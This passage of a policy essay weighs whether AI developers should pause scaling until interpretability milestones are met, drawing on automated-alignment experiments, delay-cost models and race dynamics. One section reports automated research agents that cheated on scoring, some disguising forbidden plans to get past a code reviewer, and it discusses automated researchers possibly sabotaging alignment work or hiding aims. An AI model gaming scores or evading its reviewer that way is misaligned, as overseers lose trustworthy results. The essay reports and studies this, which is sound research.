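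| Research task | What it needs | Likely effect of a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Finding failures that first appear in stronger models | A more capable model | Blocks it |
| Checking that a method works on the next generation | A more capable model, or an existing one that the method's developers have not used | Allows only a rehearsal |
| Explaining why Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor | Access to an existing frontier model, including its internals | More time, if OpenAI gives access |
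| Auditing current models for hidden sabotage | Access to existing frontier models | More time |
| Planting flaws in thousands of small models and looking for them | Staff and computing power | Speeds it up if both move |
| Reducing known failures in open-weight models | Staff or AI agents, and modest computing power | Speeds it up if they move |

Researchers could still make some progress on the second row during a stop. They could develop a monitor using only GPT-5.6 Sol and older models, freeze its settings, and then test it on Astra. This would imitate the step from a known model to an unknown one, because Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol had. But the test is only convincing once. After researchers have seen the monitor fail on Astra and repaired it, Astra is no longer an unknown model, and during a stop they would have no new model on which to test the repair.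 The test also can't reveal a kind of failure that no existing model shows.

The middle rows depend on access, which a stop alone does not provide. Outsiders can do a lot with open-weight models, as Nanda did when he replicated part of the Jacobian lens work. But they need OpenAI's permission to study Astra's internals, whether or not OpenAI is training a successor.

### An experiment with automated researchers

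A stop would hinder the research less if existing models could do much of it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. They gave the agents ten alignment failures to reduce, one at a time, in small open-weight models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

Several of the failures concern honesty, including deception (stating what the model internally represents as false), sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), hallucination (making claims that a source does not support) and concealing uncertainty. Others involve obeying the wrong person, either through jailbreaks or through prompt injection (instructions hidden in data the model is processing). The rest are power seeking, social bias, privacy violations and reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal instead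 of doing what the user wants).

Four agents first surveyed the published research on a failure. Five others then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the score for the other four to read. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

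The score combined three to five benchmarks, which are standard public tests. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

They then took the geometric mean, which penalises a method that does poorly on one of the benchmarks. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If it makes no improvement on one benchmark, its score is zero. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly weakened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

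The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. Anthropic reports that they closed 26% to 96% of the gap in the main runs. For every failure, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents hadn't been told about, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods did well in most of the longer conversations that Petri, an automated auditing tool, ran to provoke bad behaviour.

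### How the agents compared with people

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people, who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years, to spend up to eight hours devising a training method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the checks on general ability and improved every benchmark.

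The agents' lead over people is smaller than it looks in the comparison Anthropic publicised, in which the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%. The 20% is an average over six people's proposals, while the 85% comes from the best methods the agents found after many attempts. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The people also couldn't test their ideas before submitting them, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored methods. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

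The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, not counting the chips used for training, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200. A safety team could run this kind of search for every known failure without hiring anyone.

The agents mostly refined ideas that people had already published. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one known technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When the researchers accepted only proposals that another model judged sufficiently novel, the winning method did much better in the Petri audit on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference on average. These agents seem good at exploring known ideas thoroughly, but interpretability may still need new ones.

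### Would stronger agents help more?

In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. This suggests that a developer could use today's model to help align a somewhat stronger successor. But Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 to 158 on a general capability index, and it was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

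The main experiment used only Opus 4.8 as the researcher, so we can't tell from the study how much better a stronger model would do. Anthropic could test this by giving the same ten problems to several generations of Claude. If the results levelled off with recent models, a stop would do little to slow this kind of research. If each generation did much better than the last, Belrose's argument would apply to automated researchers as well as to the models they study. Anthropic already has stronger models than Opus 4.8, so if scaling stopped now, the agents could still use a better model than they did in the experiment.

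Even if agents improved steeply on the ten failures, that might be little evidence of progress towards the milestone. All ten had benchmarks that people had checked before the agents began. There is no comparable test of whether a model has no hidden aim, or whether an explanation of its computations is complete enough. AuditBench might serve as a partial test, since its 56 models have known hidden behaviours, but agents that became excellent at finding those could still miss an aim nobody had planted.

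In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe three things that may go wrong without a good test. Automated researchers might sabotage the work. They might fail to find a solution, though everyone would at least know they had failed. Or they might produce results that look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Under a gate, a known failure prolongs the stop, while an undetected error lets an unsafe model through. Stronger agents might make fewer errors, but the remaining ones could also be harder for people to spot.

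Some of Chen's agents cheated even when the scoring was automatic. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, but some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from cheating. But they warn that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that pursued high scores more strongly might tamper with the test itself.

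The researchers also did not test whether extensive training on other tasks would undo the improvements. Developers put their models through much more reinforcement learning than the small models in the study received.

### How much work would really move to safety

When a company stops a pretraining run, its pretraining staff do not automatically become safety researchers. Anthropic's current delay gives some idea of what happens. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders.

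That is a serious commitment, but the 100 people are going to security, monitoring and safeguards as well as alignment. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues and is replacing outside software with its own. This work makes sense before training a model that thieves will want, but it will not explain how the model works. If half of the 100 went into security, the delay would add about 50 people to research on alignment and monitoring. Some would need months to learn the subject, but others could help at once, since reading the internal activity of a large model requires the same engineering skills as training one.

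The reported figures cover only staff, and a stop might free far more computing power than staff. Whether that helps depends on the research. At half an hour each, training for all 1,601 methods in Chen's study would take one chip little more than a month, so a huge cluster would add almost nothing. But Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, and researchers may have to run many such trials to see a failure even once. Those trials could occupy a pretraining cluster. A company could also use the idle chips to serve more customers, which would help to pay for the stop, so if a gate depends on the extra computing power, its written terms have to reserve that power for safety. OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled to get the computing power it needed even after a public promise.

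### Sooner on the calendar, or before the danger

A simple calculation shows when the extra staff outweigh the missing models. Suppose the milestone needs *W* years of work at today's pace. If a stop doubles the effective workforce and changes nothing else, the milestone takes *W*/2 years. If scaling continues with the original workforce, and better models multiply its productivity by *r* each year, the time is:

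*T* = ln(1 + *W* ln *r*) / ln *r*

| Work left at today's pace | Stop, with twice the workforce | No stop, productivity up 25% a year | No stop, productivity doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.0 years | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 4 years | 2.0 years | 2.9 years | 1.9 years |
| 10 years | 5.0 years | 5.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 20 years | 10.0 years | 7.6 years | 3.9 years |

The growth rates are invented, and doubling the staff rarely doubles the output, but the pattern does not depend much on the exact numbers. A stop brings an easy milestone sooner and may delay a hard one, because productivity that keeps growing eventually adds more than a fixed increase in staff.

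The last two columns also assume that the amount of work stays the same while models grow, but it would probably increase, since larger models are harder to explain. Safety also depends on whether the milestone comes before a dangerous model does. A milestone that arrives in four years is little use if a dangerous model arrives in two.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote the OpenAI post proposing shared limits, expects AI to speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. He bases this forecast on what happened in mathematics. After OpenAI upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, its AI suddenly began to solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for years. He thinks a similar burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. He also expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but says this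 progress is "unlikely to be fast enough" to let pretraining accelerate as much as it could. He writes that AI had contributed only a little to OpenAI's faster progress in 2026, though it had already helped design the most recent models.

The August experiment gives a reason to take him seriously. Agents improve quickly when they can use a reliable score to check within the hour whether an idea worked. Pretraining has such a score in log-perplexity, but alignment has one only for failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because capability feedback is easier to get. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) had raised the question of whether models could speed up alignment researchers as much as they speed up model development, and nobody has yet shown that they can.

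If Pachocki is right, a stop on pretraining could help even if it delayed the milestone. Automated researchers would keep working on alignment with existing models while the faster line of research was paused. In the table's third row, where productivity doubles each year, reaching the milestone takes five years with the stop instead of three. The two extra years might be worth accepting if the alternative were training a dangerous model in the second year, but someone would have to fund all five years.

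## What does waiting without an end date cost?

A developer that must fund exactly five years of waiting can plan for them. It can let the lease on a data centre lapse, sell its existing models on long contracts and lend its pretraining staff to other teams until a fixed date. If the wait ends only when researchers reach a milestone, all of these plans are risky. Suppose Larch orders chips today for its next model, Larch 6. If the wait lasts three years, the chips will be outdated before Larch can use them for that model. If Larch orders them only after the milestone is reached, it will lose more months waiting for delivery.

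Short delays hardly raise this problem. Research and development continue on a smaller scale during Anthropic's present six-week delay, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. A company can keep its staff and machines ready for that long. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits would be much harder to plan around, because a company that signed up today couldn't estimate the cost. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the proposal leaves open what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it and who would verify it.

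A long wait without an end date also changes what people should believe about the milestone. If you don't know whether a bus route still runs, an hour without a bus is a reason to think it doesn't. Similarly, every month without success on an interpretability milestone is some evidence that the problem is harder than people thought.

### When to give up

A simple model shows how much this matters. It is an illustration, and all of its numbers are invented.

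Suppose researchers reach the milestone at a constant rate λ, so that the chance of still waiting after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Nobody knows λ, so the developer has to average over the values it considers possible. If it describes its uncertainty with a gamma distribution, a standard choice for unknown rates, the average is:

chance that the milestone is unmet after *t* years = (*b* / (*b* + *t*))^*a*

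Here *a* and *b* stand for the developer's starting beliefs. Setting *a* = 2 and *b* = 6 years is roughly like having seen researchers solve two comparable problems in six years of trying. The developer's best estimate of λ is then *a*/*b*, or one third per year. After *t* more years without a success, it has seen two successes in 6 + *t* years, and its estimate falls to *a*/(*b* + *t*).

The expected wait is the area under the curve, *b*/(*a* − 1), which comes to 6 years. Half the time, the wait would end within two and a half years, but very long waits raise the average. After three years without success, *b* rises from 6 to 9 in the formula, and the expected remaining wait becomes 9 years, three more than at the start.

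Now let *D* be the amount by which the milestone cuts the chance of catastrophe, and let *c* be the cost of each year of waiting. Both are shares of the value at stake, meaning everything people stand to keep or gain if advanced AI goes well. Over a short extra period of *h* years, the chance of success is about *h* × *a*/(*b* + *t*), and success is worth *D*. The extra waiting costs *h* × *c*. Waiting therefore pays as long as:

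*D* × *a*/(*b* + *t*) > *c*

The left side falls with every fruitless year and never recovers, so the developer should stop waiting as soon as the two sides are equal. Solving for *t* gives the longest worthwhile wait:

*t* = *aD*/*c* − *b*

With *D* = 0.10 and *c* = 0.02, this is 10 − 6, or 4 years.

| Years waited without success | Chance of getting this far | Expected remaining wait | Gain per further year, at the current rate | Cost per further year |
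|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6 years | 0.033 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 56% | 8 years | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 36% | 10 years | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 6 | 25% | 12 years | 0.017 | 0.020 |

A developer that follows the rule therefore has a 36% chance of giving up before the milestone is met. It loses 0.048 over an average wait of 2.4 years and has a 64% chance of gaining 0.10, so it comes out ahead by 0.016 on average. A developer that commits to waiting until the milestone is met eventually gains the full 0.10, but loses 0.12 over an average wait of six years. With these numbers, the gate is worth having with a four-year limit but does more harm than good without one.

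The model also shows how much the developer loses by not knowing the date. If the developer knew at the start when the milestone would arrive, it would wait only if the date was less than five years away. Its average gain would then be about 0.045 instead of 0.016, a difference worth roughly a year and a half of waiting.

### How the answer changes with the inputs

Only the ratio of *D* to *c* matters, so halving the cost of waiting has the same effect as doubling the benefit of the milestone.

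| Change to the example | Longest worthwhile wait | Chance still unmet at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 36% |
| Waiting costs half as much, or the milestone removes twice as much risk | 14 years | 9% |
| Waiting costs twice as much, or the milestone removes half as much risk | Not worth starting | – |
| Expected wait of 3 years (*b* = 3) | 7 years | 9% |
| Expected wait of 12 years (*b* = 12) | Not worth starting | – |
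| Expected wait of 6 years, but with less doubt about it (*a* = 4, *b* = 18) | 2 years | 66% |

The last row may look odd because a developer that is fairly sure the problem takes about six years gives up sooner than one that has little idea how long it takes. The second developer thinks there is a better chance that the problem is easy, so it makes sense for it to try for a while and find out.

Much of the disagreement over pauses is about *D*, which can't be larger than a person's estimate of the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of slowing AI down, cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10%. It also uses the AI Futures Project's figure of 75% for the chance of losing control of AI if development goes at full speed. In the example, someone who puts the risk at 5% would not begin the wait, while someone who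 puts it at 75% and expects the milestone to remove 50 of those percentage points would wait up to 44 years. They could want opposite rules even if they agreed about the state of interpretability research.

The example also assumes that the milestone is reliable. If the check wrongly passes 30% of the dangerous models, a milestone that should have removed ten points of risk removes only seven, and the longest worthwhile wait falls from four years to one. The example assumes a constant yearly cost too. If the cost rose each year by a tenth of its starting value, as idle machines aged and staff left, the developer should give up waiting after about 2.2 years. Finally, *D* is only this large if nobody else builds the dangerous model in the meantime.

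The cost *c* also has to include the danger from models already in use, since a stop does not remove them. Gan separates this danger, which grows each month a model runs, from the danger of moving to a stronger model. In Gan's scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, a one-year pause at the start adds a risk of about 1.8% from models already running, which is nearly all of the 0.02 in the example. Pausing is still the better choice in this scenario because it assumes that a year of safety research cuts all later danger by almost two thirds.

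### What a year of delay is worth

The example rests on the assumption that a year of waiting loses 2% of what is at stake. Papers on timing reach very different answers, mainly because researchers count different things as being at stake.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, concludes that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years in settling space. He estimates that the group of galaxies around ours has about 10 trillion stars, each able to support 10 billion people. If a civilisation will one day settle them all, every second of delay loses more than 10 trillion possible lives, which is a reason to hurry. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades loses only a tiny share of the total, while extinction loses all of it.

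This depends on counting possible future people equally with living ones, and on not discounting the future. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a year's delay would lose about 1% of the future's total value, and cutting risk by one percentage point would justify roughly one year of delay instead of 10 million. An open-ended stop could also become an existential risk by Bostrom's definition if it turned into a permanent ban on advanced AI. He defines an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, and a permanent ban could do the second. So on this view a developer should be willing to wait almost any length of time, provided that the wait ends.

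In 2003, Bostrom wrote that people who care only about those who exist now or will come to exist must weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates this trade-off for people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them an average of 1,400 more years. Under these assumptions, launching immediately increases average life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If success added only 20 years to the average life, that cut-off would fall to 33%.

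The paper then allows for waiting. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe today, and suppose that safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, at a continuous rate *r*. With a yearly death rate of *m*₀ = 1/40 before launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one, the best delay is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in the square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The formula gives these delays in years:

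| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

A long wait is unnecessary if research reduces the risk quickly and usually pointless if it does so slowly, but a developer facing an open-ended wait doesn't know how quickly the risk will fall. With a starting risk of 50%, it should wait nearly ten years if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and not at all if research removes a hundredth. The developer may have to wait several years to tell which rate is closer to the truth, which is another reason to keep reassessing whether to wait.

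Discounting can lengthen or shorten the delay that Bostrom finds best. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, a discount rate of 3% lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years if life after a successful launch is longer but no better than life now, because the extra centuries count for less. If life afterwards is so much better that the years before it hardly matter, the same rate shortens the best delay from 9.1 to 3.6 years, because an impatient person wants the good life to start soon.

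In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses a simple model to ask how long society should keep using an AI technology that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. In the model, society should stop when a year of life is worth 10 times what a person consumes in a year, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. The ratio is about six in the United States, judging by how much people pay to avoid risks, and it rises as people get richer because they have more to lose.

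How quickly they reach that point depends on how fast extra money loses its value to them. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption is worth the same, they should continue for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, another common assumption in economics, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and the total risk of extinction is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not use the technology at all under either assumption.

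At a risk aversion of 2 or more, even infinite wealth would make life only a little better. In Jones's model, at a risk aversion of 2, it would raise a person's well-being by one sixth, which would justify a single gamble with at most a 14% chance of extinction. Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra money does and so can justify much larger risks. Bostrom's figures are so high because he attributes nearly all the benefit to longer lives.

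We can compare these views by converting each into a yearly cost of waiting and using that cost in the earlier example. The resulting lengths of wait are not Bostrom's or Jones's conclusions.

| What counts | Cost of a year's delay, as a share of the value at stake | Longest worthwhile wait in the example |
|---|---|---|
| All possible future lives, no discounting | 0.0000001% | About 200 million years |
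| Unlimited wealth, risk aversion of 2, 3% discounting | 0.43% | 41 years |
| 55 times today's wealth, logarithmic utility, 3% discounting | 1.2% | 11 years |
| Lifespan of people alive today, no discounting | 2.4% | 2 years |

The difference between the rows is meaningful, although nobody should plan to wait 200 million years. The discount rate doesn't affect the answer in Jones's simple model, because both the wealth and the extinction would be permanent. It matters for a delay because the loss is temporary. Cutting the rate to 1% would reduce the losses in the two middle rows to a third of their size.

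The last row also does not show how much people differ. On these numbers, someone who expects to live ten more years would not wait at all, because each year of delay loses them almost a tenth of the value at stake, while someone with 70 years left would wait almost nine years. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable, and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, though it is far from certain that AI would soon save most of them.

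Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. A commenter in the paper's forum discussion predicted that people would suggest acceleration is desirable by citing a technically correct calculation that assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. The reply was that concern for people alive today may be one part of a more plausible moral view and is worth studying separately. In the forum version, Bostrom told readers not to fixate on the numbers and said he had left out the perspective of his 2003 paper because of length.

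These models can also contain ordinary mistakes. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's work to include pauses. A correction in August 2025 explained that the program had sometimes chosen a decision that was better than similar ones but not the best overall, and that the corrected code found cases in which some pause was best after all. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily it could be rational to accept risks of a few per cent. Since an invented growth rate or a small programming mistake can change a model's answer from "pause" to "go ahead", the models are more useful for finding out what people disagree about than for setting a date.

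### What happens when the stop ends

Chipmakers can keep working while training is paused, and research on training methods may continue too. When the pause ends, a developer may have far more computing power and better algorithms than when it began, and can quickly make up for lost time. People in the field call this stored-up potential an overhang. Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire. He thinks the resulting leap could be riskier than steady progress, and the world would have had no chance to get used to the models in between. In an extreme case, the pause might last until ordinary consumer hardware could run a dangerous model, and then nobody could control who built one.

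Gan's model can be used to estimate the effect. It covers an 18-month period in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, and research speed grows with its square root. After a one-year pause, the developer therefore has four times the computing power and does research twice as fast. If it then spends its usual half of that power on making models more capable, Gan's equations imply that it makes the 18 months of progress in about 11 months, finishing about five months late instead of twelve.

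There is some historical support for this. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* argues that AI advanced so quickly after ChatGPT because much of what it needed, including a huge chip industry, already existed. The essay compares this to the World Wide Web, which spread fast in the 1990s because people already had computers, modems and telephone lines. But other customers had paid for most of that equipment. A long stop on training would remove one of the main reasons to buy AI chips, so the stock of chips might grow much more slowly than it does now. The size of the slowdown would depend on sales of existing models, which also need chips.

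Algorithmic progress is harder to hold back, because small experiments usually continue during a stop. If AI systems speed up pretraining research as soon as Pachocki expects, ideas could accumulate faster than chips. But a method that works in a small model may not work in a large one, so some of the accumulated ideas will fail when tried at full scale.

In Gan's model, catching up quickly after a pause adds no danger, because the danger of moving to a stronger model depends on how far a developer advances, not how fast. The developer therefore gains from a pause even if it hurries afterwards, since the knowledge from the pause protects every later model. Bostrom worries that speed matters too, because people need time to notice that something is going wrong and respond. The experience with Astra partly supports him, since a developer in a hurry would have less time to look for new problems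 like those testers found in it.

A developer doesn't have to use all the extra computing power at once. Gan points out that after a year's pause, it could follow the original path exactly a year late, using one eighth of its computing power instead of one half. Most of the rest could go to safety research. In one version, the developer spends a year on safety research alone and then puts all its spare computing power into safety until the 18 months are over. Even if research is only 69% as productive as the scenario assumes, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the scenario's full-speed case. But customers get no service for two and a half years and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If research is as productive as assumed, a pause of seven and a half months is enough, and customers lose about 4%.

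So the leap is avoidable only if the gate also limits scaling after it opens, for instance by allowing one doubling of computing power per safety case. If computing power doubled every six months during a four-year stop, it would grow 256-fold, and the developer would need eight steps to use it all. At two months per safety case, that would take sixteen months. The developer would have to accept this extra wait after meeting the milestone, when it would be most impatient to start.

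If catch-up after a year's pause means that powerful AI arrives only five months later, its benefits are also delayed by only five months. Anyone who counts catch-up as a danger of pausing should also count this shorter delay as an advantage.

### Expiry dates and review dates

A gate can guarantee a limit on risk or a limit on delay, but it can guarantee both only if someone knows how productive the safety research will be. In Gan's example, meeting a monthly limit on risk takes at least 17 months of safety work at the assumed productivity, and a deadline allows 30 months for all development. If the research turns out half as productive, the safety work alone takes more than 34 months, so the developer must either miss the deadline or exceed the risk limit. An expiry date on the gate would let development proceed on time with the risk limit unmet, while a gate without one would hold development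 past the deadline until the limit is met.

The usual objection to an expiry date is that everyone knows how long they have to hold out. Suppose Larch's gate lapses after four years whatever the research shows. In the first year, reaching the milestone could save Larch three years of waiting, so it has good reason to pay for interpretability research. With three months left, success can save it at most three months, so it makes more sense to cut the research budget and start preparing the next training run. Outsiders would also have less reason to believe that Larch cares about the condition.

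But a promise to wait forever isn't credible either if everybody can see that the company will break it. Anthropic's original promise to stop for as long as its safety measures lagged behind had no expiry date, and the company withdrew the promise before having to keep it for long. In the waiting model, a developer that honestly weighs the pros and cons will want to stop waiting after four years. If it says so at the start, it gives up no waiting that it would actually have done, and people can plan for the end of the pause.

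A harder problem is that a company can lose more by waiting than the world does. If lost sales meant that each year of waiting cost Larch the equivalent of 0.03 instead of 0.02, Larch would want to stop waiting after eight months, even though four years would be best for the world. A four-year limit would then make Larch wait longer than it would choose to, so someone else would have to enforce the limit.

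A review date avoids some of these difficulties because it makes someone look at the evidence without settling the answer beforehand. Anthropic's delay, which the company will review in January, works in roughly this way. The default if reviewers can't agree matters more than the date. If the pause continues by default, those who want to resume scaling have to make the case for it. If scaling resumes by default, that burden falls on those who want to wait, and a company can resume simply by dragging out the argument.

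Reviewers can also take account of partial results, which isn't possible with a fixed expiry date. Suppose Larch's researchers have not reached the milestone after four years but have solved another problem of about the same difficulty. In the model, that counts as a third success in ten years, which raises the estimated rate of success from 20% to 30% a year and the longest worthwhile wait from four years to nine. The rule would have to name the intermediate results that qualify in advance, so that Larch couldn't present every minor finding as a success. Larch's rise from four hidden aims to seven might qualify, but being stuck at seven wouldn't.

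Repeated reviews might postpone a launch again and again, even if every reviewer believes it should happen eventually, because people often dread an immediate risk much more than a distant one. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water and thinks "not today" each time. The same can happen without any individual being inconsistent if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, because a wait of a few more decades suits them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this in most cases, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

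One way to guard against both kinds of drift is to review the condition every year and set a date when a weaker but still demanding rule will replace it. After four years, for example, Larch might be allowed to train a model with twice the computing power of Larch 5, under constant monitoring and with outside testers on site. This gives up on proving that the model is safe, which would be a mistake if the danger were as great as the AI Futures Project believes. It is still better than having a tired board improvise a rule in the fifth year. It would also limit the damage from another of the failures Bostrom lists, in which people pause too early, conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would have helped.

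## Can one developer wait while its rivals continue?

Larch's four-year wait makes sense only if nobody else trains the dangerous model in the meantime. Larch can't stop its competitors from training it, and critics of a one-sided stop think this makes waiting pointless.

### The argument from rivalry

Critics first point to how short a leading developer's lead is, meaning the time a rival would need to match its current best model. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Amodei says the leading US companies are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead major Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. He gives no separate figure for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the strongest of these come from Chinese developers, so six to 12 months is a reasonable guess for them too. Amodei's figures are themselves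 one executive's estimates, and Zvi thinks the American lead over China is larger.

An open-ended stop could easily outlast any of these leads. In the earlier waiting example, Larch's researchers have an 8% chance of reaching the milestone within three months and a 27% chance within a year. So Larch would probably lose its lead over both its American and Chinese rivals before it could resume.

A developer that waited alone would lose much of the money, talent and influence it needs to carry on. 80,000 Hours points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release better models and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. Lower revenue would leave less money for the safety research that the company stopped to do. Governments and other companies would also have less reason to listen to a developer whose models were out of date.

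If Larch pauses, it may fall behind by more than the length of the pause. In an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. If Larch stopped for a year while its rivals worked at double speed, they would make as much progress as they previously made in two years. 80,000 Hours expects the effect to grow if AI systems take over all AI research, because a rival might then make several months' worth of progress during a one-month pause.

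A less careful company builds the dangerous model anyway, perhaps a few months later than Larch would have, and Larch is too far behind to help make it safe. In February 2026, Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to stop.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a model to argue that developers will launch early however bad the resulting catastrophe could be. In standard investment theory, a company that could make a costly and irreversible mistake gains by delaying, and gains more the worse the mistake would be. But if the winner of a race gets a large advantage, the fear of coming second makes waiting less attractive, and if the catastrophe would hit everyone, staying out of the race protects nobody.

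That conclusion depends on how much risk each developer adds. Suppose Larch's closest rival, Alder, will launch regardless of what Larch does, and its launch carries a 20% chance of catastrophe. If only the first launch matters and the two developers are equally careful, the chance is 20% whether or not Larch goes ahead, so the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to Larch's decision. But if each launch carries its own independent 20% risk, the total risk is 36% if both launch and 20% if only Alder does. Waiting would then do some good, and it would do more good the worse the catastrophe would be. Theft adds risk in this way because every extra dangerous model is another target for thieves.

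Amodei also concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field. If he is right, a leader that stopped would slow its rivals a little, since they would have less to copy and no one to catch up with.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned the argument into a simple mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

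The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0. If the winner succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, the team regards the two as equally bad.

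Take a race between Larch and Alder in which complete safety would cost either of them a year of delay. Larch is three months ahead, a lead of 0.25 on this scale, and both companies know it. Larch would like to take as many precautions as it can without tempting Alder to overtake it. Writing Δ for the lead, Alder can overtake only by choosing a level of safety below *s* − Δ, so at best it gets almost *s* − Δ. If it lets Larch win, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. Alder therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as:

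*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*) × *s*

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*

With an enmity of 1, Larch can take three months of precautions, a safety level of 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, it can take six months, and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. If the enmity is 0.25 or less, Larch can take the whole year and eliminate the risk.

So a leader with completely hostile rivals can wait exactly as long as its lead, as the critics say, but it can wait longer if its rivals would mind its victory less. With an enmity of 0.5, Alder values Larch's success half as much as its own. Larch has a 50% chance of success, so letting it win is worth as much to Alder as a 25% chance of succeeding itself. Alder could overtake Larch only by taking less than three months of precautions, and its own AI would then have at most a 25% chance of working, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

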